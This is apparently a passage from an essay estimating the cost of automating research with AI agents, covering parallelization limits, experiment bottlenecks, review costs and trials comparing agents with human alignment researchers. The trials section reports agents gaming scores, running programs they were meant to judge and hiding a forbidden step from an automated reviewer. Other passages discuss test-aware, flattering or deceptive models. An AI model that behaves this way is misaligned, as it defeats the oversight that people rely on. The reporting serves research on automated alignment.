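Wentworth accepted that many things divide well, including production lines, but objected that a single part that doesn't divide can stop a plan that relies on division. This objection is strong against HCH, where everyone has only an hour, but weaker against a buyer of computing power, who can give an indivisible part to one copy and let it run. Soares's short pieces last five years, or 10,000 times as long as a turn in the example tree.

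Such a buyer can't yet give a five-year piece to one copy, because even the best current models have time horizons of about a working week. Dividing the government's thousand expert-years into week-long pieces would make 50,000 of them. If one copy needed a week to plan and combine the work of ten others, and further copies managed the managers, management would take about 5,600 copy-weeks and add 11% to the work. But the managers would have to decide which ideas to pursue and notice when separate results don't fit together. The agents in the Kirgis study did the engineering without help but failed at deciding which ideas to pursue.

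### How economists count duplicated effort

Economists usually avoid asking how a particular project divides. They assume that the speed of research grows with the number of researchers *R* raised to a power λ (lambda):

speed = constant × R^λ.

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses ¾, so doubling the researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make it 178 times as fast.

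At the start, the government's question was equivalent to fifty people working for twenty years. If *R* copies do the work instead, each has to work for

20 × (50 / R)^λ years.

The table applies this formula with the log-based token count, 100 tokens a second and $8,500 per expert-year. It includes λ = ½ because nobody knows the right value for AI models.

| Copies | Time, λ = ¾ | Cost, λ = ¾ | Time, λ = ½ | Cost, λ = ½ |
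|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 289 days | $8.5 million | 289 days | $8.5 million |
| 100 | 172 days | $10 million | 205 days | $12 million |
| 1,000 | 31 days | $18 million | 65 days | $38 million |
| 10,000 | 5 days | $32 million | 20 days | $120 million |
| 1 million | 4 hours | $100 million | 2 days | $1.2 billion |

Meeting the six-month deadline would take 93 copies and about $10 million if λ is ¾, or 126 copies and $13.5 million if λ is ½. Over this range, duplicated effort costs a few million dollars and doesn't threaten the project.

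The last row is hard to believe. Twenty years of research by fifty people would be finished in four hours, but one copy of the model writes only 1.4 million tokens in that time, or about a hundredth of an expert-year by the log-based count. The formula has no minimum time, whereas Soares's toy model has a minimum of 25 expert-years that no number of copies can reduce.

Historical data can't settle the value of λ, because they show its effect only in combination with another number. Economists also assume that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, at a rate they call β (beta). In the long run,

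growth of technology = growth of research effort × λ / β.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which put β at 3.1 for the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 if λ is 1. If λ is ¾, β is 2.4. The ratio of λ to β is almost the same in both cases, and both fit research effort growing 4% a year and technology growing 1.25%. But they imply very different results for a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers, which has never happened.

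The same ratio determines whether automated research would keep speeding itself up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, considers an AI that does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Better algorithms let those computers do more research, which produces better algorithms. If λ/β is above 1, progress keeps accelerating and, in the model, becomes infinite in a finite time, which economists call a singularity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated a whole economy with this kind of feedback. When they fully automated software research and 5% of research elsewhere, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years.

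### Is there a limit to the number of useful copies?

The economist Phil Trammell thinks that models with a constant λ are wrong exactly where their predictions become dramatic. His 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

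He therefore adds a second limit, the number of researchers that current methods can keep usefully busy. Useful research effort is the smaller of this number and the number of researchers available. He calls these methods parallelization technology. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He thinks this technology improved fast enough in the past that the shortage of researchers usually mattered more. Automation could reverse that by increasing the supply of researchers faster than these methods improve.

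What follows depends on how quickly the methods improve:

- If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right.
- If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, progress explodes later than the models predict.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

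Trammell sees two obstacles to dividing AI research among many copies. Experiments are partly serial, because a training run consists of computations that depend on earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating plans and learn from one another's results. AI models should be much better at this than people, since a new copy starts with everything its predecessors wrote down. He expects a large one-time gain from that, but the need to coordinate would still limit how far the work can be divided.

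He also worries that copies think too much alike, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers could eventually make teams of models more varied than human teams.

Trammell doesn't estimate the limit, and says that hardly anyone has studied it. He concludes that automated research will still probably lead to a technological explosion, but that past growth rates can't show when. He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same task, such as training a small language model faster, and seeing how far each team gets in a fixed time. He also suggests checking whether past improvements on such a task depend on one another. People could have found independent improvements all at once, but improvements that help only when combined with earlier ones probably had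 to come in order.

For the government, the upper rows of the table are therefore much safer than the lower ones. Going from 50 copies to 100 requires no more coordination than a medium-sized institute manages. Nobody has shown that 10,000 copies can share one research question without running out of useful things to do.

### 950 agents for 21 hours

Anthropic came close to such a test in September 2026, when it announced that its AI, Claude, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Together they ran for about 19,950 hours, roughly what one expert works in ten years. The enzymes lie next to repeated stretches of DNA, an arrangement similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

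Ten expert-years of running time may be much more or much less than ten years of an expert's work. A search like this is also among the easiest kinds of research to divide, because each agent can examine its own part of the database and few need to know what the others have found. In Jermyn's terms the problem is broad, so the result provides little evidence about the 25-year pieces in Soares's model.

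The novelty of the discovery is disputed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, said that a team there had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its unpublished research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

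Mestre didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that its scientists had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. If he is right, people supplied the knowledge of what to look for, which is the hardest part to divide, and the agents did the part that divides easily. If Anthropic is right, the agents took 21 hours to reach a finding that a specialist team had spent years on, though the team had presumably learned other things about the enzymes in that time.

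In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. Another 950 agents could suggest functions overnight, but someone would have to test those suggestions in a laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny, human scientists do all the lab work at Anthropic.

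## What must be paid for besides the thinking?

Besides tokens, most research projects have to pay for work that faster models don't speed up, such as the laboratory tests that the new enzymes still need. Someone also has to be paid to check the results before a government acts on them.

### Waiting for experiments

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a job. If that part takes a fraction *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

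S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. Suppose a project spends 70% of its time on thinking and 30% waiting for experiments. At 100 tokens a second, a model gets through a speech-based expert-year about 150 times as fast as a person, so

S = 1 / (0.3 + 0.7 / 150) ≈ 3.3.

A ten-year project would take just over three years, and only 17 days of that would be thinking. By the log-based count, the model is only 25 times as fast as a person, but the project would still run 3.05 times as fast. The choice of token count changes the price of an expert-year tenfold but has little effect on how long the project takes.

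The limit is stricter when the part being sped up took only a small share of the original time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses AI in hardware design, gives the example of a project that spends 20% of its time writing candidate designs. Writing them 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. Even if the thinking in the government's project became instantaneous, the project could meet its six-month deadline only if experiments took up no more than 2.5% of the original twenty years.

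The formula assumes that thinking and experiments never overlap, which is too pessimistic. During a 30-day experiment, one chain running at 100 tokens a second can generate 259 million tokens, or about two log-based expert-years. Gustafson's law, the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's, describes using extra capacity this way, to do more work in the same time rather than finish the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) acknowledges that this helps with routine problems, but treats human judgment on unfamiliar problems as the part that extra agents can't shorten.

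Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), 22% to 35% of the proteins Claude designed attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory would need about three to five tests per success instead of seven to ten.

### Laboratories, training runs and theory

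Some laboratory work can be sped up much more than the rest. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated that future AI might speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25. With both speedups, the project in the example would run 53 times as fast. But these are upper limits, and the eight senior researchers they consulted were sceptical of such gains in designing and running experiments.

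One protein engineering project in their review took six months with automated testing, including shipping delays. The people who ran it thought better planning could cut that to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two. Robots can also run experiments side by side. A chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once completed 688 experiments in eight days, roughly 40 times as fast as manual work. Running experiments side by side helps much less if each one depends on the result of the last.

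Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models research in which AI does everything except the physical work. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026), output on a fixed budget would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics. It would rise only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Amdahl's law would limit the gain to 2.5-fold for that share, so laboratories in the model presumably spend some of their savings on more experiments. The model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, so even a threefold gain looks optimistic.

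Some laboratory results also cost much more than the thinking behind them. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) puts the cost of finding one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography at about $100,000, and the work can take years. The same money buys almost 12 log-based expert-years from Claude Fable 5.2.

Experiments on AI systems don't need a laboratory, and small ones are cheap. The 3,000 chip-hours that Epoch AI gave each model in its research test would cost $6,000 at $2 an hour. But running 10,000 chips for 30 days would cost $14.4 million at the same rate, more than the $8.5 million for the government's thousand expert-years of thinking. Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's computing power, warns that alignment research could become this expensive. If ordinary training produced deceptive models, researchers might have to try many ways of training a model from scratch. And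 if each 30-day run depended on the one before, only six would fit into six months.

The limit doesn't apply to pure theory, because no step has to wait for the physical world. Pure theory includes mathematics, theoretical computer science and most philosophy, and therefore much of the reflection in Christiano's proposals. Ordinary software comes close to avoiding the limit, since many tests take seconds. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), the Google economist Mihai Codreanu says that computational fields can "close the entire loop in silico", but adds that they still need good data and enough computing power for large simulations.

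### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, ran the best survey so far of what happens when thinking speeds up and experiments don't. They asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. The scientists said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Some 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

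That is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts, though the evidence is weak. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Codreanu and colleagues also didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, and a longer list would matter little if the ideas were bad. Codreanu suspects many are worth considering.

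At least some AI hypotheses are good. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case in which an AI took two days to propose a hypothesis that a team had spent most of a decade working to prove. If the team had started with the AI's suggestion, it could have skipped the search for the idea but would still have had to do the experiments.

Of the scientists who saved any time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is less than two hours. But for a thousand expert-years of work, even a tenth is 100 person-years of checking, and the government would need 200 people to finish it in six months.

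### Reading a thousand years of reasoning

Reading everything would take longer still. A thousand expert-years in the reference case produce 15.6 billion words, which would take one person some 540 working years to read at 240 words a minute. Meeting the six-month deadline would take more than a thousand full-time readers. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the reading would cost about $160 million, nearly 200 times the price of generating the text with Fable 5.2. By the log-based count, the reading would take about 3,300 person-years, which is longer than the thousand that people would need to do the research themselves.

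The government could ask for short reports instead. If each expert-year ended in a 5,000-word report, one person could read all thousand reports in about two months. But that person would see only what the model had included, and in Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs that had given it a lucky result. Spot checks of the raw text help find faults that occur throughout the project. Reading a random 1% of the speech-based text takes 5.4 person-years but has a 99% chance of missing a fatal mistake that appears in only one passage.

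Mathematics has a much better substitute. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical tests, which are slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematical solutions that a computer can check at negligible cost. If a machine has checked a proof, nobody needs to read the reasoning, but people still need to read the definitions and the theorem, because the machine can't check whether these match the real question. For example, a proof that an AI system can't send data outside its network is worth little if the definition of the network leaves out an engineer's laptop.

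People can test things that they can run but can't prove correct. If a design passes 10,000 random tests, its users can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. A fault that appears once in a million uses would have only a 1% chance of showing up in those tests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which isn't true for an AI that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

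Another model could read everything. Having Fable 5.2 read the 125 billion generated tokens of the log-based case once would cost about $1 million. But copies share blind spots, and models are still poor judges of research. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with these ratings. A small model trained on the ratings did much better, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. However, the scientists tended to favour ideas like their own, so a model that learns to agree with them may learn that preference too.

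Harder work also seems to need more human attention. Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied over half a million messages from academic scientists to ChatGPT (*Science at the Frontier*, 2026). The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task required more expertise.

### Can anyone check conceptual research?

Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research is mostly about checking the research. He wants AI systems that can safely do this research at least as well as the top human experts, and he thinks success depends heavily on whether people can tell good work from bad. Developers use such judgments to train models and to notice when a model has gone wrong. If reviewers can't judge a model's arguments, the model may learn to flatter them or exploit their mistakes, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

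In some fields, people can measure progress with a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Most science has no such measure, but experiments and mathematics eventually settle many of its disputes. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work that can't be tested in either way when someone needs to judge it. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they never get to see the answer. His examples include philosophy and futurism, where experts disagree for much longer than they do in physics. He also includes some alignment research, such as describing dangers that nobody can test for yet, or deciding whether a collection of evidence shows that a system is safe.

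This definition is narrower than it sounds. It excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance, because the theory made predictions that astronomers could check. Work can also stop meeting the definition over time. Discussions of deceptive AI, for example, were mostly theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to run experiments on them.

Carlsmith considers several replies, including that people already judge one another's conceptual work, and that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment unaided must also think they would recognize a solution. He answers that people usually have some evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and may have less evidence of this for an AI. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

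Conceptual work might even be easier to automate, since feedback on it doesn't have to wait for experiments. Carlsmith thinks the leading models are already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But doing philosophy and judging it may be different skills, and in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A more hopeful reply is that companies have a commercial reason to solve the same problem, since business strategy and product design are hard to evaluate too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but worries that better methods could arrive too late.

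He would therefore automate the testable research first and use it to improve how the rest is checked. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how best to use AI to review AI. They could also study whether a model that is honest where people can check it stays honest elsewhere, and develop tools for examining models' inner workings. He is cautiously optimistic that this first stage doesn't require major advances that nobody can test, though he expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require some.

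Other researchers think conceptual work is almost the only kind that matters, partly because a superintelligence might take control before anyone could safely experiment on it. Carlsmith replies that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through work they could test. The comparison is fair for systems whose failures people can survive and learn from, but it is less reassuring for the first system whose failure would be irreversible.

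Philosophy needs no experiments, but its conclusions are among the hardest to check. Mathematics also needs no experiments, and its results are easier to check, so it is the best case for long machine deliberation. Some parts of the government's question are like philosophy and others are like mathematics, but answering it also requires experiments.

### A sample budget

The budget below is for the government's thousand expert-years. The prices come from the figures above, but the numbers of experiments and specialists are guesses.

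| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1,000 log-based expert-years on Claude Fable 5.2, one attempt | $8.5 million |
| Small experiments | 200 runs of 3,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour | $1.2 million |
| Large training runs | 3 runs, each using 10,000 chips for 30 days at $2 an hour | $43.2 million |
| Checking by a model | One reading of all generated text by Fable 5.2 | $1 million |
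| Checking by people | 50 specialists for six months at $150 an hour | $7.5 million |
| Total | | $61.4 million |

Thinking makes up only 14% of the government's total cost. Without the large training runs, the total falls to $18.2 million and thinking makes up almost half of it. A question in pure mathematics might need no experiments and only five people to check the definitions, at a cost of $750,000. Thinking would then make up more than 90% of the total.

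If the fifty specialists did nothing but read for six months, they would get through less than 1% of the raw text. Most of their work could overlap with the research since, as Carlsmith notes, people can review results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. The final decision, though, has to wait until the end.

The schedule is harder to meet than the budget. The 15 expert-years of reasoning that must happen in order take 164 days in fast mode, and three large training runs in sequence take another 90. If the runs can't overlap with that reasoning, the project misses its deadline by more than two months, not counting the time specialists need to evaluate the answer. At 750 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take 29 days, which would leave the specialists about two months for that evaluation.

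## How does the bill compare with that of a human research team?

The sample budget came to $61.4 million, and only $8.5 million of that paid for thinking. A human team would need the same experiments and the same outside specialists to review its answer. The comparison therefore depends mostly on what a thousand years of researchers' time would cost.

### The price of a thousand human years

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report paying experienced alignment researchers $150 an hour, the same rate METR uses in its estimates. Ord puts a software engineer at $120 an hour, and Greenblatt allowed $300 for a top expert. The table converts these rates to yearly costs, at 2,000 hours a year, and adds two assumed cases: a university researcher with a salary of $90,000, benefits worth 30% of salary, and overheads of 50% on salary and benefits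 combined; and an AI-company researcher who costs $1 million a year in pay, stock and overheads. A few famous researchers cost far more.

| Researcher | 1 expert-year | 1,000 expert-years |
|---|---|---|
| University researcher (assumed) | $176,000 | $176 million |
| Software engineer at $120 an hour | $240,000 | $240 million |
| Alignment researcher at $150 an hour | $300,000 | $300 million |
| Top expert at $300 an hour | $600,000 | $600 million |
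| AI-company researcher (assumed) | $1 million | $1 billion |

These human-team costs are 21 to 118 times the log-based price of $8,500. The comparisons below use $300,000 for the human team, which is probably a little below the full cost because the hourly rate leaves out offices and managers.

At that rate, the human version of the government's project costs $300 million for thinking and $51.9 million for experiments and specialist review, for a total of about $352 million. The machine version is 35 times cheaper for the thinking but less than six times cheaper overall, because chips and reviewers cost the same in both versions.

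The human team also can't realistically meet the six-month deadline. Fifty people would take twenty years. If the work divided perfectly, 2,000 people could finish it in six months. With the economists' allowance for duplicated effort (λ = ¾), it would take about 6,800 people and $1 billion in pay. If everyone spent a quarter of the week in meetings, that team would have to be a third larger. These figures assume the people are already in place. If hiring takes three months and learning the project takes another three, no time is left for the work. An existing institute of fifty would avoid that delay, but it could do only 25 expert-years of work by the deadline.

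### Cost per year, cost per result and time to an answer

A low price per expert-year doesn't guarantee a low price per answer. Suppose a question would take one researcher a year, and a reviewer needs a week, at a cost of $6,000, to decide whether to accept any proposed answer. A buyer has three options:

- hire one researcher, who has a 60% chance of producing an acceptable answer;
- run 299 unsupervised agents at once, each with a 1% chance;
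- hire a researcher to spend 400 hours directing one agent, with a 30% chance.

The success rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for work of this length. The table uses the log-based price for the agents and assumes that fifty reviewers are available and that the two options with a researcher can be retried after a failure.

| Option | Cost per expert-year | Cost per accepted result | Time to an accepted result |
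|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | $300,000 | $510,000 | 20 months on average |
| 299 unsupervised agents | $8,500 | $1.45 million | 8 weeks, with a 95% chance |
| A researcher directing an agent | $68,500 | $250,000 | 8 to 9 months on average |

The unsupervised agents are the fastest and cost the least per year, but they cost the most per accepted result. Their 299 attempts cost $4.3 million and produce three acceptable answers on average. A buyer who needs only one answer still has to pay for all the attempts, so the cost per accepted result understates what that buyer pays. The agents finish writing in two weeks, and reviewing their answers takes most of the total time.

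A buyer with a fixed budget would choose the researcher directing an agent. The government has only six months, so it might have to choose the unsupervised agents. If the agents' chance of success were one in a thousand, the government would need ten times as many reviewers to keep to the same schedule, and people might then be the only practical choice.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

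AI companies still employ human researchers and have given them agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At those rates, 250 working days would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who maintain its computers.

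The amounts have since grown quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports from the company's November update that the median reached $2,400 a day in October, or $600,000 a year. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day, which would be $5.75 million a year.

Epoch AI fitted curves to OpenAI's data, allowing the growth rate to change at certain dates, and found that usage had recently been doubling about once a month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). The rise in the median from $600 per researcher per day in August to $2,400 in October fits that rate. This growth can't continue for long, because another year of it would bring the median to almost $10 million.

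These figures use the prices OpenAI charges its customers. OpenAI presumably pays less than that to run its own models, but if customers would otherwise have bought the same capacity, the list price is a better guide to what the company gives up by using it.

The figures also don't give the cost of replacing a researcher, because the company pays for the agents on top of the salary, and the researcher still chooses the work and judges the results. In August, planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. A researcher who costs $300,000 and uses $600,000 of inference costs three times as much as before, and the extra spending makes sense only if it produces enough extra research.

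#### What an hour of agent time costs there

In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. With the spending figures, this gives a rough hourly price. If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% used at least $600, the average was at least $940 a day. Over 3.1 agent workdays, that is at least $38 an hour, or $76,000 for 2,000 hours.

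That is nine times the log-based price of an expert-year. The agents may have used faster modes or reread longer histories than the agents in RE-Bench, and may also have achieved more in an hour than an expert does. Either way, a buyer who expects to work the way a leading laboratory does should probably budget well above $8,500.

#### What the money buys

Much of the work still needs a person. Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The November update estimated how often agents finished without any:

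| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers had also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may come from better task selection rather than better models. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run models, according to Udinmwen.

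In a survey in the same update, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Suppose this means that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without. At October's median usage and list prices, the six would use $3.6 million of inference a year, so the exchange would break even if each of the four researchers given up cost $900,000 a year. That is plausible at OpenAI but far above what a university pays. The respondents weren't spending their own money, and they may have had different levels of usage in mind.

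Measures of output are harder to interpret than spending. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to make each accepted change by 41 core contributors to Codex. By these estimates, contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler.

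METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI, which reports the estimate, notes that it didn't come from a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is right, a near-doubling of the rate of progress is much smaller than the growth in agent use at OpenAI, where the median bill quadrupled in two months. Amdahl's law probably explains some of the difference, because the agents don't shorten training runs or meetings.

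METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomized trial, gives a cleaner estimate of what a better model adds to a person's work. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so the newer model would save money if it added less than that to the bill. The trial was a pilot, and because it compared only the two models, it can't show how much either saves over working without AI.

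### Trials with people on the other side

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports a trial in which copies of Claude, with tools for running experiments and a forum for sharing results, worked on the problem of how a weak model can teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it can.

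Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 for tokens and model training, or $22 an hour per agent.

The human researchers probably cost about as much as the agents. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour would earn $16,800. The agents scored more than four times as high, but they also had seven times as many hours and were free to invent methods, while the people refined existing ones.

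The $18,000 bought a record score, but not a method shown to improve a production model. The agents had worked on chat data. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human score. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, so another might have worked.

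The people running the trial also had to watch for cheating. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, but the $22 an hour doesn't appear to include the time this took.

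#### Twenty-eight researchers and their best ideas

The larger trial by Chen and colleagues, from August 2026, covered ten common faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the scores. They continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. A method failed if it noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

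The 28 human researchers had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. On three of the seven, no human idea both reduced the fault and passed the test of general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to surpass the best human idea.

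An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in inference. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. At that rate, 2,000 hours cost $8,000, very close to the log-based price of an expert-year. The $4 rate is also a tenth of the one that OpenAI's August figures imply, so the price of an agent's time seems to depend heavily on how people use it.

The human researchers had a serious disadvantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could try something, see the result and try again. The agents' final score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, some of which will have been high by chance. A fairer trial would let the researchers run experiments for a week, as the two people in the April trial did.

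The unequal rules still don't easily explain some of the results. The agents' methods still worked on an unseen test and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help, which suggests that they could find their own directions on this kind of problem. In an early experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the same ten faults. That is a better sign for real products than the April result, although it doesn't cover the model's behaviour more generally.

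Cheating was less common than in many agent experiments but still needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues found it in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

#### The kind of task that suits them

Both trials gave the agents a numerical score they couldn't edit and experiments cheap enough to repeat many times. People had already decided which fault mattered and how to measure it. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

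Chen and colleagues propose that people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The parts of the government's project that fit this pattern could be very cheap. But when Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to write two research papers without a score to aim at, both were rejected, so a cost per accepted paper can't be calculated.

Even on well-scored tasks, spending more may eventually stop helping. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests, from what it calls a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional work. After that, they needed a stronger model or better software to make progress. Two agents weren't as good as two people, presumably because both could find the same easy improvements and neither could find the hard ones. A month of work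 at $150 an hour costs about $25,000, so an agent that does it for $1,000 is a bargain, but spending $12,000 on the same agent wouldn't buy a year's progress.

### Why an agent's hourly cost rises near its limit

Ord measured this effect with a chart that METR published alongside its tests of GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's time horizon grows as its spending limit rises. Ord defines the hourly cost as the cost of the attempt divided by the time a person would need for the task. If an attempt costs $20 and the task would take a person two hours, the hourly cost is $10, however long the model runs.

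A person's hourly cost stays roughly constant, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. A model's hourly cost first falls and then rises as spending increases. At small budgets, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the model can complete. The hourly cost is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where doubling the spending exactly doubles the length. Beyond that point, doubling the spending less than doubles the length. Ord puts the saturation point where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the task by only 1%.

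Hourly costs varied widely. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its most cost-effective point and $13 where its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as Ord's human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most cost-effective point and $350 an hour at its limit, which was tasks of an hour and a half.

These prices are for attempts that succeed half the time. At $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $240 per attempt with GPT-5 and $480 per success, twice the cost of the engineer. Ord also found that models capable of longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He concluded that the longest tasks on METR's charts may be impractically expensive when a model first completes them.

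The evidence is thin, as Ord says. He read the numbers off a chart of a few models from 2025, and he suspected that it overstated OpenAI's prices by several times. The chart also shows what a model had achieved when the testers cut it off at each budget, so a model that gives its answer only at the end looks useless at low budgets, even if it could have finished sooner when told to spend less.

The main reply to Ord is that bills also grow because tasks are longer, so a rising bill is a problem only if it rises faster than the human cost of the same work. On this view, better models mostly extend the range over which cost and task length rise together.

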